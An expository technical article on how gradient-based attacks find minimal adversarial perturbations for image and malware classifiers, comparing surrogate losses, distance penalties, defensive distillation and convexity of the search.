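# Surrogate losses and distance penalties in the search for adversarial perturbations

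## The closest misclassified input and why it is hard to find

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give the wrong label. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a viewer to notice, and a network that had recognised the picture now labels it an ostrich. Security researchers study these perturbations because spam and malware filters face opponents who look for them. Other researchers use them to measure the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified input, which is the size of the smallest change that succeeds.

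Finding exactly the smallest change that makes a classifier err takes too much computation for large networks. Practical methods search for it with gradients, and many minimise the sum of a surrogate loss, which stands in for whether the classifier has erred, and a penalty on the size of the change.

### Logits, margins and what the attacker knows

A neural-network classifier takes an input x, here a list of n numbers such as pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and computes a score z_i, called a logit, for each class i. It outputs the class with the largest logit. A final step, the softmax, usually turns the logits into probabilities p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For example, logits of 4, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it does not affect which class the classifier outputs.

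Whether an attack succeeds depends on the margin, a gap between two logits. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, and the margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. If the first class above is the true one, the margin is 4 − 3 = 1. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular label, and the margin is the largest other logit minus the target's. If the target is the third class, the margin is 4 − 1 = 3. Either attack succeeds when its margin is zero or less. A targeted attack has a stricter condition for success, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat an untargeted attack as a substitute that requires less computation but is often less accurate than running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

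In the white-box attacks discussed here, the attacker knows the model and can compute how each logit responds to each pixel. NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Few real attackers know that much, but Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that assuming they do lets the designer learn the worst case. The assumption is also more realistic than it looks, because an attacker who can only query a model may train a copy of it and attack the copy.

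### Measuring a perturbation

Let δ be the perturbation, the list of changes to the n input values. Four measures of its size are common. L0 counts the nonzero entries, L1 adds up their absolute values, L2 is the Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest absolute change to any entry.

| δ | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

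A large change to one pixel and small changes to many pixels can have the same L2 size, but the first is smaller by L0 and L1 and the second by L∞. (L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves it unchanged.) "Closest" therefore has no meaning until someone picks a measure, and the choice matters a good deal in high dimensions. On MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly, and they use them largely because earlier work did.

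### Two ways to pose the search

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked for the nearest image that the classifier assigns to a chosen class t. With C(x) for the label of x, their minimum-distance search reads:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The last condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel within its valid range. Without it, the solution might not be a valid image. The solution need not be unique, because two different images can be equally close to the original.

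The alternative is to fix the distance first. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013 despite the later year of its online posting, considered a detector that flags an input as malicious when a score g is zero or more. Their attacker solves a fixed-budget search:

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

Here d is a distance and d_max is the attacker's distance budget. They preferred this because a defender can thwart an input that only just crosses the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly. A sensible attacker therefore uses the whole budget to get the input misclassified with confidence.

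*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, describes both searches as parts of one problem with two conflicting objectives, low loss and low distance. In principle, either search can be used to solve the other's problem. Given a perfect solver for the fixed-budget search, one could approach the minimum distance by halving the budget after a success and enlarging it after a failure. But solvers are imperfect, and the result at a single budget reveals little about slightly larger budgets. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) objects that a hard limit may miss an attack that would have worked at a slightly larger size.

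### From a step function to a penalty

Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, but the misclassification error is flat except where it jumps. For example, suppose a classifier labels numbers below 0.7 as A and all others as B, and the search starts at 0.2, which is correctly labeled A. The error is 0 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong. It is 0 at 0.2, 0.21 and 0.69, so its derivative is zero at all three points. At 0.7 the error jumps to 1, and the derivative does not exist. The error and its derivative at the starting point therefore give no information about the direction of the boundary or its distance. The same is true for an image classifier, whose inputs have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

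The logits behind the label do vary as the input changes, so a search can use the gradients of a surrogate loss, a function f of the logits or probabilities. Carlini and Wagner require that f(x + δ) be zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs the target. The margin meets this condition, and so does max(margin, 0), which has a slope while the attack is failing and is flat once it succeeds.

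That still leaves a constraint, f(x + δ) ≤ 0, on a complicated function. The penalty form moves it into the objective:

minimise D(δ) + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The distance penalty D, usually a norm or its square, pulls the search back towards the original input, while the surrogate loss pushes it towards the wrong label. The penalty weight c multiplies the loss and sets the trade-off between the two. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the distance by a constant instead, which is equivalent when their constant equals 1/c.

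In a one-dimensional example, suppose the margin is 1 − 2δ, so that the attack first succeeds at δ = 0.5, and the search minimises δ² + c · max(1 − 2δ, 0). While the margin is positive, the derivative is 2δ − 2c, which is zero at δ = c. With c = 0.2, the search settles at δ = 0.2, where the margin is still 0.6 and the attack has failed. With any c of 0.5 or more, it settles at δ = 0.5, the smallest change that works. If c is too small, the search stops before it reaches the boundary, and finding a large enough value takes a further search over c.

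Writing the problem this way also lets an attacker use a different distance measure, or add criteria to the objective, without changing the general method, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

### Convexity, and what happens without it

The search in one dimension could not go wrong because its objective is convex. A function F is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph:

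F(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λF(a) + (1 − λ)F(b) for all a, b and all λ between 0 and 1

Every local minimum of a convex function is global. Suppose a were a local minimum and some other point b had a lower value. By convexity, every point between a and b would then have a value below F(a), including points arbitrarily close to a, so a could not be a local minimum. A descent that reaches a local minimum has therefore found the lowest possible value, wherever it started.

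In the penalty form, the distance term is convex because every norm is, including L1, L2 and L∞. The box is also a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two valid images is itself a valid image. The difficulty comes from the surrogate loss, because the logits of a neural network are generally not convex functions of the input. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their method would give the exact answer with a convex loss but gives an approximation with a network.

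Non-convexity alone does not prove that the search is hard, because some non-convex problems are easy. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, a 2019 paper that introduces a minimum-distance attack, describes the exact problem as NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, which means that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Even approximating the distance is hard in general. For networks of n rectified linear units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an L1 distance within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum unless P = NP. Both results concern the worst case, so how well gradient descent works on networks that people actually train is an empirical question.

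### The two papers of 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST traces them to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two studies of spam filters, from 2004 and shortly after, which showed that a few well-chosen words could get a spam message past a linear classifier. Biggio and Roli complain that later authors forgot this history and dated the field from 2014. In 2013, two groups independently used gradient optimisation to find inputs that non-linear models misclassify.

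Szegedy and colleagues minimised their penalty objective with a box-constrained version of L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. They report finding an adversarial image that was hard to tell from the original for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Their results for a small network trained on MNIST show how much the direction of a perturbation matters. Adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, so random sampling around an image would not have revealed the network's vulnerability.

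Biggio and colleagues attacked small neural networks and support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap. Their algorithm is an early method similar to today's direct gradient attacks. It lowers the detector's score by gradient descent and projects the input back whenever the change exceeds the budget. They tested it on a detector that identifies malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing them may corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were enough to evade the linear support vector machine almost every time.

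Biggio and colleagues concluded that the neural networks seemed far more robust because the search was failing. Far from the decision boundary, the networks' output was almost flat, so gradient descent stalled after a few steps or never started. When they added a term that drew the search towards regions dense with legitimate files, the descent could continue, and it evaded the same networks much more often.

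### Why a weak search flatters the defender

As that episode suggests, an attack can only give an upper bound on the minimum distance to a misclassified input. A search that finds one at distance 0.5 proves that the minimum is at most 0.5, but does not rule out another at 0.1. A poor search therefore gives a loose bound. A lower bound requires a verifier, a procedure that proves no misclassified input exists within some radius. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) explains this distinction for classifiers built from decision trees, for which the exact verification problem is NP-complete.

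Finlay and Oberman give a simple lower bound. If the untargeted margin is m and can fall by at most L per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than m/L can succeed. In the one-dimensional example above, m is 1 and L is 2, so the bound is 0.5, which is exact. For a real network, L has to account for the margin's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and they warn that the resulting bound can be quite poor.

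Defenders more often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack with a given budget. This measure also tends to overstate robustness, because each perturbation the attack misses counts as a success for the defence. The standard example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks succeeded on every image they tried. NIST describes the field as having a history of such reversals.

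In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how loose the upper bounds are in practice, using an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for exact verification. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack from ten images towards each of the nine wrong labels, then used a verifier to check for anything closer, bisecting the radius until they knew the minimum to within 0.001. In L∞ the verifier finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases the attack's average distance was 0.042, against an average true minimum of 0.038, and the average improvement per case was about 12%. In some, however, the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's result because, as expected, descent had ended in a local minimum. Random restarts helped little, but a small initial step towards the true solution was enough to correct the search.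 These 38 cases were probably easier than the rest, since the attack's average distance over all 90 was 0.063.

Lower bounds have often been looser still. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, a 2017 paper that also computes exact distances on small MNIST networks, found that the best certified L∞ bound was less than half the true value. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared certified bounds with the distances that a gradient attack reached on ten MNIST images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified bound was between 1.5 and 5 times smaller than the attack distance. Together with the exact results of Carlini and colleagues, this suggests that on small networks much of the gap between the two comes from the verifier and only a modest part from the attack, although the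 three studies used different networks.

That reassurance may not hold for large models. The 2019 paper on the boundary attack reports that the attacks then in use sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum distance. Cinà and colleagues run more than a hundred attack implementations on the same input and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds. This is the best available reference where exact verification takes too much computation, but it is still only an upper bound on the minimum distance.

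## The surrogate loss that replaces the misclassification test

The penalty form does not specify which function f should replace the misclassification test. Many functions fall to zero at or near the decision boundary, but they approach it with different slopes. The choice of f can determine whether an attack succeeds. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same optimiser with seven different losses, four produced the target label every time, and the other three did so for about half of the images.

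### Cross-entropy, hinge and softplus

Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. In a targeted attack on class t, the attacker minimises

−log p_t = log(Σ_j exp(z_j)) − z_t

The derivative of −log p_t is p_t − 1 with respect to the target's logit and p_i with respect to any other logit z_i. A descent step therefore raises the target's logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability. In an untargeted attack on an input of true class y, the attacker instead maximises −log p_y, whose derivative with respect to z_y has size 1 − p_y.

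The hinge on the logit margin uses only two logits at a time. The targeted margin m is the largest other logit minus the target logit z_t, and the hinge is max(m, 0). While the attack is failing, the hinge's derivative is 1 with respect to the largest other logit, −1 with respect to z_t, and 0 with respect to the rest.

Softplus, log(1 + exp(m)), is a smooth version of the hinge. Its gradient is the gradient of the margin m multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 when m is large, exactly 1/2 at the boundary, and close to 0 when m is very negative. With two classes, the softplus of the margin is the cross-entropy. With K classes, cross-entropy is the softplus of a slightly different quantity, in which log Σ exp(z_i) over the other classes replaces the largest other logit. This quantity differs from the margin by at most log(K − 1), or about 2.2 for ten classes.

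An attacker can also apply the hinge or the softplus to probabilities, for instance max(p_r − p_t, 0), where r is the most probable class other than t. This looks like a small change, but the softmax now sits between the loss and the logits, and the derivative of p_t with respect to z_t is p_t(1 − p_t), which is almost zero when p_t is near 0 or 1. The earlier example, with logits of 4, 3 and 1 and the third class as the target, gives these derivatives:

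| Loss | First logit | Second logit | Target's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p_t | 0.705 | 0.260 | −0.965 |
| Hinge on the logit margin | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Softplus of the logit margin | 0.953 | 0 | −0.953 |
| Hinge on the probability gap | 0.233 | −0.174 | −0.059 |
| max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 0.025 | 0.009 | −0.034 |

With the hinge on the probability gap, a descent step here raises the second class's logit about three times as much as the target's, because shifting probability to the second class is the quickest way to take it from the top class. The gradients also depend on the scale of the logits. If all three logits were ten times larger, the target's entry in the gradient would be about −1 for each of the first three losses, but for max(0.5 − p_t, 0) its magnitude would shrink to roughly 10⁻¹³.

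### Which losses are convex in the logits

Cross-entropy is convex in the logits because it is the log of a sum of exponentials, which is convex, minus the linear term z_t. The targeted margin is convex because it is the maximum of the linear functions z_i − z_t. The hinge and the softplus are increasing convex functions of the margin, so they are convex in the logits too.

None of the losses on probabilities is convex in the logits. They are bounded above because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and a convex function defined for all logits can be bounded above only if it is constant. As the gap between the target's logit and its rival's shrinks at a steady rate, a convex loss is steepest at the start, while a bounded loss is nearly flat when the gap is large and steepens only near the boundary.

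Unlike the targeted losses, the untargeted losses are not convex in the logits. The untargeted margin is the smallest of the functions z_y − z_i, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The untargeted cross-entropy attack minimises log p_y, which is also concave. Running a separate targeted attack on each wrong class restores convexity in the logits, though not in the pixels.

### A test of seven losses

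Carlini and Wagner compared the losses on 1,000 MNIST instances. For each instance and loss, they searched for a good penalty weight c in 20 steps of bisection. At each step they ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. The figures below are from the runs that used a change of variables to keep every pixel in range. The mean L2 distance and the first success rate are for a random target class, and the last column is for the hardest target class.

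| Loss | Formula | Convex in logits | Mean L2 | Success | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy | yes | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| f2 | hinge on the probability gap | no | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| f3 | softplus of the probability gap | no | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| f4 | max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | no | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| f5 | −log(2p_t), as corrected below | yes | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
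| f6 | hinge on the logit margin | yes | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| f7 | softplus of the logit margin | yes | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The mean distances in the table cover only successful attacks. The mean for f2 is the smallest, but it is misleading because f2 failed on more than half of the instances, presumably the harder ones. When the search instead clipped pixels back into range after each step, f2 succeeded 74% of the time, at a mean distance of 15.06. Among the losses that always succeeded, f6 did best, and the Carlini-Wagner attack uses it.

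Cross-entropy is the worst only among the four losses that never failed, though the paper calls it the worst of all seven. The other three sometimes failed to find a perturbation, and an attacker would surely prefer a somewhat longer one to none.

Two of the printed formulas also appear to contain errors. The paper gives f1 as one minus the cross-entropy for the target class, and minimising that would drive the search away from the target. Reversing the sign repairs it. It gives f5 as −log(2p_t − 2), but 2p_t − 2 is never positive, so the logarithm does not exist. The likeliest correction is −log(2p_t), which reaches zero when the target's probability is one half. (Another candidate, log(2 − 2p_t), would be nearly flat at the start, like f4, and so would probably have failed as often.)

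If these corrections are right, f1 and f5 are the same loss up to a constant and perhaps a factor, which the search over c would absorb. They should have produced the same distances, but the table lists 4.35 for f1 and 3.58 for f5. The f5 distance is the one to expect from cross-entropy, because it nearly matches the distance for the softplus of the margin, a closely related loss. The f1 row is therefore weak evidence against cross-entropy. The safer conclusion from the experiment is that losses on probabilities fail and losses on logits do not.

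### Why one penalty weight cannot suit a probability loss

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the change in gradient along the path from an image to an adversarial example. They followed a straight line between the two for each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The target's logit rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9), so the target's probability followed an S-shaped logistic curve. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and about half a million times larger, 2⁻¹, at the closest adversarial example.

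No fixed c can balance the loss against the distance over such a range. If the penalty is the plain norm, its slope is 1, and the search leaves the original image only if c times the slope of the loss is greater than 1. With a loss slope of 2⁻²⁰, c has to exceed a million. This agrees with their measurements, in which c could range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ and averaged 10⁶ for f4. (A squared norm has zero slope at the original image, so the search can start with any c, but with a small one it stops almost at once.) Near the boundary, the same c makes the loss outweigh the distance by a factor of several hundred thousand, so the search takes whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, however long the perturbation becomes. The margin, by contrast, changes at a roughly constant rate along the path, so a single c can work throughout.

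Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to f1, the targeted cross-entropy, but it does not fit. The derivative of this loss with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when p_t is tiny. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) works out the gradient for three stages of a targeted search. While the network is at least 90% confident in some other class r, the gradient is approximately that of z_r − z_t, the same as for the margin. It weakens in the middle stage, when no class has 90% confidence, and approaches zero once the network is confident in the target. The gradient therefore starts strong and weakens as the search succeeds, the reverse of the pattern that Carlini and Wagner describe.

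Untargeted cross-entropy starts with a small slope when the network is confident in the true class. The slope is 1 − p_y, so if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.999999, the slope is one millionth. An attacker can escape this flat region and still use cross-entropy by switching to the targeted version.

Another drawback of cross-entropy in a minimum-distance search is that it keeps decreasing after the attack has succeeded. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the margin was 1 − 2δ, and the hinge gave a solution at the boundary, δ = 0.5, for every c of 0.5 or more. With two classes and cross-entropy in place of the hinge, c = 1 still gives δ = 0.5, but c = 2 gives about 0.75, which is 50% more than necessary. The search over c can correct this, but it has to be more precise than with the hinge.

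### Defensive distillation

The best-known consequence of a badly chosen loss is the apparent success of defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. The defender softens the probabilities by dividing every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. Both networks are trained at a high T, and the second is then run with T set back to 1.

During training, the second network learns to produce logits about T times larger than usual, to make up for the division. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. When the division is removed, the softmax gives the winning class a probability of almost exactly 1. The other probabilities are so small that 32-bit arithmetic often rounds them and their gradients to zero. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues,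 which used the cross-entropy, then had no gradient to follow and stopped.

The attack worked again when Carlini and Wagner replaced the cross-entropy with a loss on the logits. It also worked with the cross-entropy if they first divided the logits by T, which shows that rounding caused the failure and that the cross-entropy itself was usable. A program that computes the targeted cross-entropy directly from the logits, as log Σ exp(z_j) − z_t, never needs the tiny probability p_t and keeps a slope close to −1 with respect to z_t. This doesn't help the untargeted version, because its slope depends on 1 − p_y, which really is almost zero.

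Their measurements across temperatures support the same diagnosis. In the original work on distillation, attacks on MNIST succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With the logit loss, the mean distance to an adversarial example had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. Distillation did increase the mean L2 distance for a random target, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. (These distances come from the paper's main evaluation, where the MNIST distances are about half those in its test of seven losses.) Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which seems fair for MNIST but less so for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled.

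An older attack that picks pixels by their effect on the logits also failed on distilled networks, so using logits is not enough by itself. That attack gives equal weight to changes in every logit, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the logit of a very unlikely class by 15. Distillation magnifies such irrelevant variation. The hinge avoids this problem because it depends only on the target's logit and the largest other logit. The fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, kept failing even after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they do not know why.

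### Asking for confidence

The hinge stops at the boundary, which suits a search for the smallest perturbation but leaves the input barely misclassified. Carlini and Wagner therefore add a confidence parameter, κ, to the loss:

f(x + δ) = max(m, −κ)

With κ = 0, this is the ordinary hinge. With κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by 20, which makes the target e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as probable as the next most probable class. The loss remains convex in the logits. A positive κ requires a longer perturbation, so the run no longer estimates the minimum distance. But it lets the penalty form produce an input that stays misclassified if the boundary moves a little, which Biggio and colleagues wanted from the fixed-budget search.

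Attackers mainly use κ to fool a network whose gradients they cannot compute. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and tested whether adversarial examples for one also fooled the other. The success rate rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off near 100%. When the second network had been trained with defensive distillation, reaching 100% took κ = 40. The defence thus failed even against an attacker who never computed the distilled network's gradients. Distillation had hidden the gradients that lead to adversarial examples but had not removed the examples.

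κ is measured in units of logits, so whether a given value is large or small depends on the network. A lead of 20 is very large when the logits' absolute values add up to about 6, but small when they add up to 482. Cross-entropy has no equivalent control, because its gradient shrinks toward zero as the target's probability approaches 1.

### Removing the scale of the logits

If a defender multiplies every logit by 100, the predicted labels stay the same, but the margin and its gradient become 100 times larger. An attacker using the penalty form then needs a c that is 100 times smaller. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), the default loss of a direct gradient attack called Auto-PGD, removes this dependence by dividing one gap between logits by another. In its targeted form, with y the true class and z_(k) the k-th largest logit, the attacker minimises

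(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − ½z_(3) − ½z_(4))

In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) write the numerator as z_t − z_y, which suits an attacker who maximises the ratio. Suppose the logits are 4, 3, 1 and 0, the first class is the true one and the third is the target. The ratio then has a magnitude of 3/3.5, or about 0.857, and multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change it. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. Since the loss is the same function of the pixels before and after scaling, its gradient is also the same. The inflated logits that distillation produces therefore give the defender no protection against this loss, which has no softmax that could saturate.

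The ratio has three drawbacks. It needs at least four classes. It is also not convex in the logits. When the true class has the highest logit and the target the second highest, the ratio is concave in the true class's logit. Finally, it violates the condition that f is zero or less exactly when the attack succeeds. If the true class has a logit of 2, the target 3 and a third class 5, the ratio is negative although the classifier does not output the target.

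Scale invariance mainly helps an attack on networks with unusual logits, and it does not guarantee a stronger attack on ordinary networks. Lin and colleagues ran Auto-PGD for 100 iterations with the cross-entropy loss, the scale-invariant DLR loss and the targeted margin loss. The targeted margin loss performed best on six of seven CIFAR-10 models and on their ImageNet model.

### When rivals take turns

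The margin also has a weakness, because it accounts for only one competing class at a time. Lowering the leading class's score may let another class take the lead, and the next step then lowers that one while the first recovers. Lin and colleagues show an attack on a CIFAR-10 image in which two classes alternated in the lead, with the target class behind both, until the iterations ran out. To see how common this was, they counted how often the prediction switched to the same class during an attack. On one adversarially trained network (one whose training includes perturbed images), 226 of 512 images had at least ten such switches at some distance budget, and on another, 265 of 512 did.

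Their remedy, the minimal-difference loss, adds up the deficits against every class that is ahead of the target:

Σ_i max(z_i + s − z_t, 0)

The constant s, set to 10⁻¹⁵, makes a tie count as a failure. The loss is convex in the logits because it is a sum of hinges. For the earlier logits of 4, 3 and 1 with the third class as the target, its derivatives are 1, 1 and −2, so one step lowers both rival logits. Classes with logits already below the target's add nothing to this loss, though they do add to the cross-entropy.

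With the minimal-difference loss, Auto-PGD found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples than with the other losses, depending on the dataset and model, and the predictions switched back and forth less often. This range suggests that cycling hinders the attack much more on some networks than on others. When only one class scores above the target, the loss has the same gradient as the margin, so cycling can still occur if two classes take turns scoring above the target.

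### When maximising cross-entropy misses an error

The problems so far arise because the search gets stuck or goes astray, but the untargeted cross-entropy can also mislead a search that works perfectly. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the cross-entropy is useful in training because it is an upper bound on the classification error (up to a constant factor), so lowering it pushes the error down. The attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error rises.

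Cross-entropy can be higher for a correct classification than for an error. Suppose there are 1,000 classes. In one output, the true class has a probability just above 1/1000 and every other class has slightly less. In another, the true class has just under 0.5 and a wrong class has just over 0.5. Only the second output is an error, but the cross-entropy is about 6.9 for the first and 0.69 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it prefers the first. This happens because cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, which can be low even when it is the highest. The difference between the two losses grows with the number of classes.

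They also construct a full search problem with a linear classifier of two inputs and three classes, whose logits are

z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₁

The input (0, −1) has logits (1, 0, 0), and its correct class is the first. The attacker may move the input by an L2 distance of up to 0.8. After a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂), the logits are (1 − δ₂, −δ₁, δ₁).

Maximising the cross-entropy here is equivalent to maximising δ₂ + log(exp(δ₁) + exp(−δ₁)). Increasing δ₂ lowers the true logit. Changing δ₁ in either direction raises one wrong logit and lowers the other by the same amount, which increases the second term by at most δ₁²/2. Under the perturbation budget, this change also reduces the largest possible δ₂ by at least δ₁²/1.6, which outweighs the increase. The maximum is therefore at (0, 0.8), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier is still correct. Because this is the exact global maximum,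 restarts or a better optimiser would not help.

An attacker who instead maximises the third class's margin, z₃ − z₁ = δ₁ + δ₂ − 1, moves equally in both directions. The perturbation is about (0.57, 0.57) and the logits are about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier outputs the third class. The cross-entropy here is 0.92, lower than the 0.97 at the point where the cross-entropy attack failed. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the cross-entropy attack fails at every budget below 1. An evaluator relying on the cross-entropy attack would overestimate this input's robustness by about 40%.

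The example is a strong argument against untargeted cross-entropy, but a weaker one against cross-entropy in general. If the attacker minimises −log p₃ with the same budget, the best perturbation is about (0.68, 0.43), with logits of about (0.57, −0.68, 0.68), and the attack succeeds. The untargeted loss fails because the attacker can reduce it by lowering the true class's probability without favouring a particular rival, whereas the targeted loss falls only when the chosen class's probability rises.

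Robey and colleagues prove that the margin has no such gap for any classifier. If the largest value of z_j − z_y over all wrong classes j and all perturbations within the budget is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error. Otherwise, ties aside, no perturbation within the budget causes an error. This guarantee requires the global maximum, which gradient ascent on a neural network may not find. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate ascent on z_j − z_y for each wrong class and keeps the best result, so its computation grows with the number of classes.

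Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), tests BETA on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. An adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.9% against 40 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard direct gradient attack, and 43.6% against ten steps of BETA. The comparison somewhat favours BETA, which takes ten steps for each of nine wrong classes and so computes 90 gradients. On nine leading robust models, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that ran for 100 iterations with five restarts. A targeted version of Auto-PGD, also with 30 steps, matched BETA on one of these models and was marginally stronger on the other eight. Much of BETA's advantage over projected gradient descent may therefore come from attacking each wrong class separately, as targeted Auto-PGD also does,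 rather than from its loss.

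## Cases in which the search really is convex

The targeted cross-entropy, hinge and softplus losses are all convex in the logits, but an attacker changes pixels, so whether the search is convex depends on how the classifier turns pixels into logits. With a linear classifier, the targeted search is convex, and the simplest cases have a short closed-form solution. With a deep network, the search is generally not convex, so researchers replace the network with something simpler. They use some of these replacements to find attacks and others to prove that no attack exists within a certain distance.

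### From logits to pixels

A linear classifier computes its logits as z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. This function is affine, so a point partway between two inputs maps to the point the same fraction of the way between their logits. If a loss f is convex in the logits, its graph between any two logit vectors never rises above the straight line joining its values at the ends, so f(Wx + b) is convex in x. The distance penalty and the box constraint are also convex, so the penalty form is a convex problem.

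A deep network bends the segment. Let relu(u) = max(u, 0), the function that a rectified linear unit computes, and suppose that a network with one input and three such units has the margin

m(δ) = 1 − 2 relu(δ) + 3 relu(δ − 0.4) − relu(−δ)

To the right of the original input, the margin falls from 1 to 0.2 at δ = 0.4 and then rises again. To the left, it falls half as fast but reaches zero at δ = −1. The hinge is convex in the margin, but the objective δ² + c · max(m, 0) is not convex in δ. A descent that starts to the right, the steeper direction, stops at δ = 0.4 for every c of 0.4 or more, and the attack fails because the margin there is still positive. Once c exceeds 4.2, the objective is lowest at δ = −1, but the descent still stops at 0.4 however large c is.

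Szegedy and colleagues' remark that their penalty method is exact for convex losses needs a qualification, even for a linear classifier. Convexity guarantees that descent minimizes the objective, but the minimum need not be the closest input with the target label. Suppose the target's logit is behind two rivals by 1 − δ₁ and −δ₂, so that it starts 1 behind the first and level with the second. The shortest successful perturbation is (1, 0), with an L2 length of 1. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the second rival drops further behind, so the shortest successful perturbation it can give, for any c, is about (1, 0.57), which is 15% longer. The hinge on the margin is zero exactly when the attack succeeds, so it gives the closest input once c is large enough.

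### One target or any wrong label

In a targeted attack on a linear classifier, the attacker needs z_i ≤ z_t for every other class i. Each condition is linear in δ, so the successful inputs form a convex polyhedron, and finding the nearest point of a convex set is a convex problem.

In an untargeted attack on a linear classifier, the inputs that keep the true label form the polyhedron, and the attacker has to get out of it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the minimum distance as the distance to the polyhedron's complement, which is not convex. The margin is concave in the pixels as well as in the logits, and descent on it can miss the closest misclassified input. In one dimension, suppose the true class leads one rival by 2 − 5δ and another by 3 + 10δ. The margin starts at 2, and descent moves right and succeeds at δ = 0.4, but the closest misclassified input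 is at δ = −0.3, where the second rival catches up.

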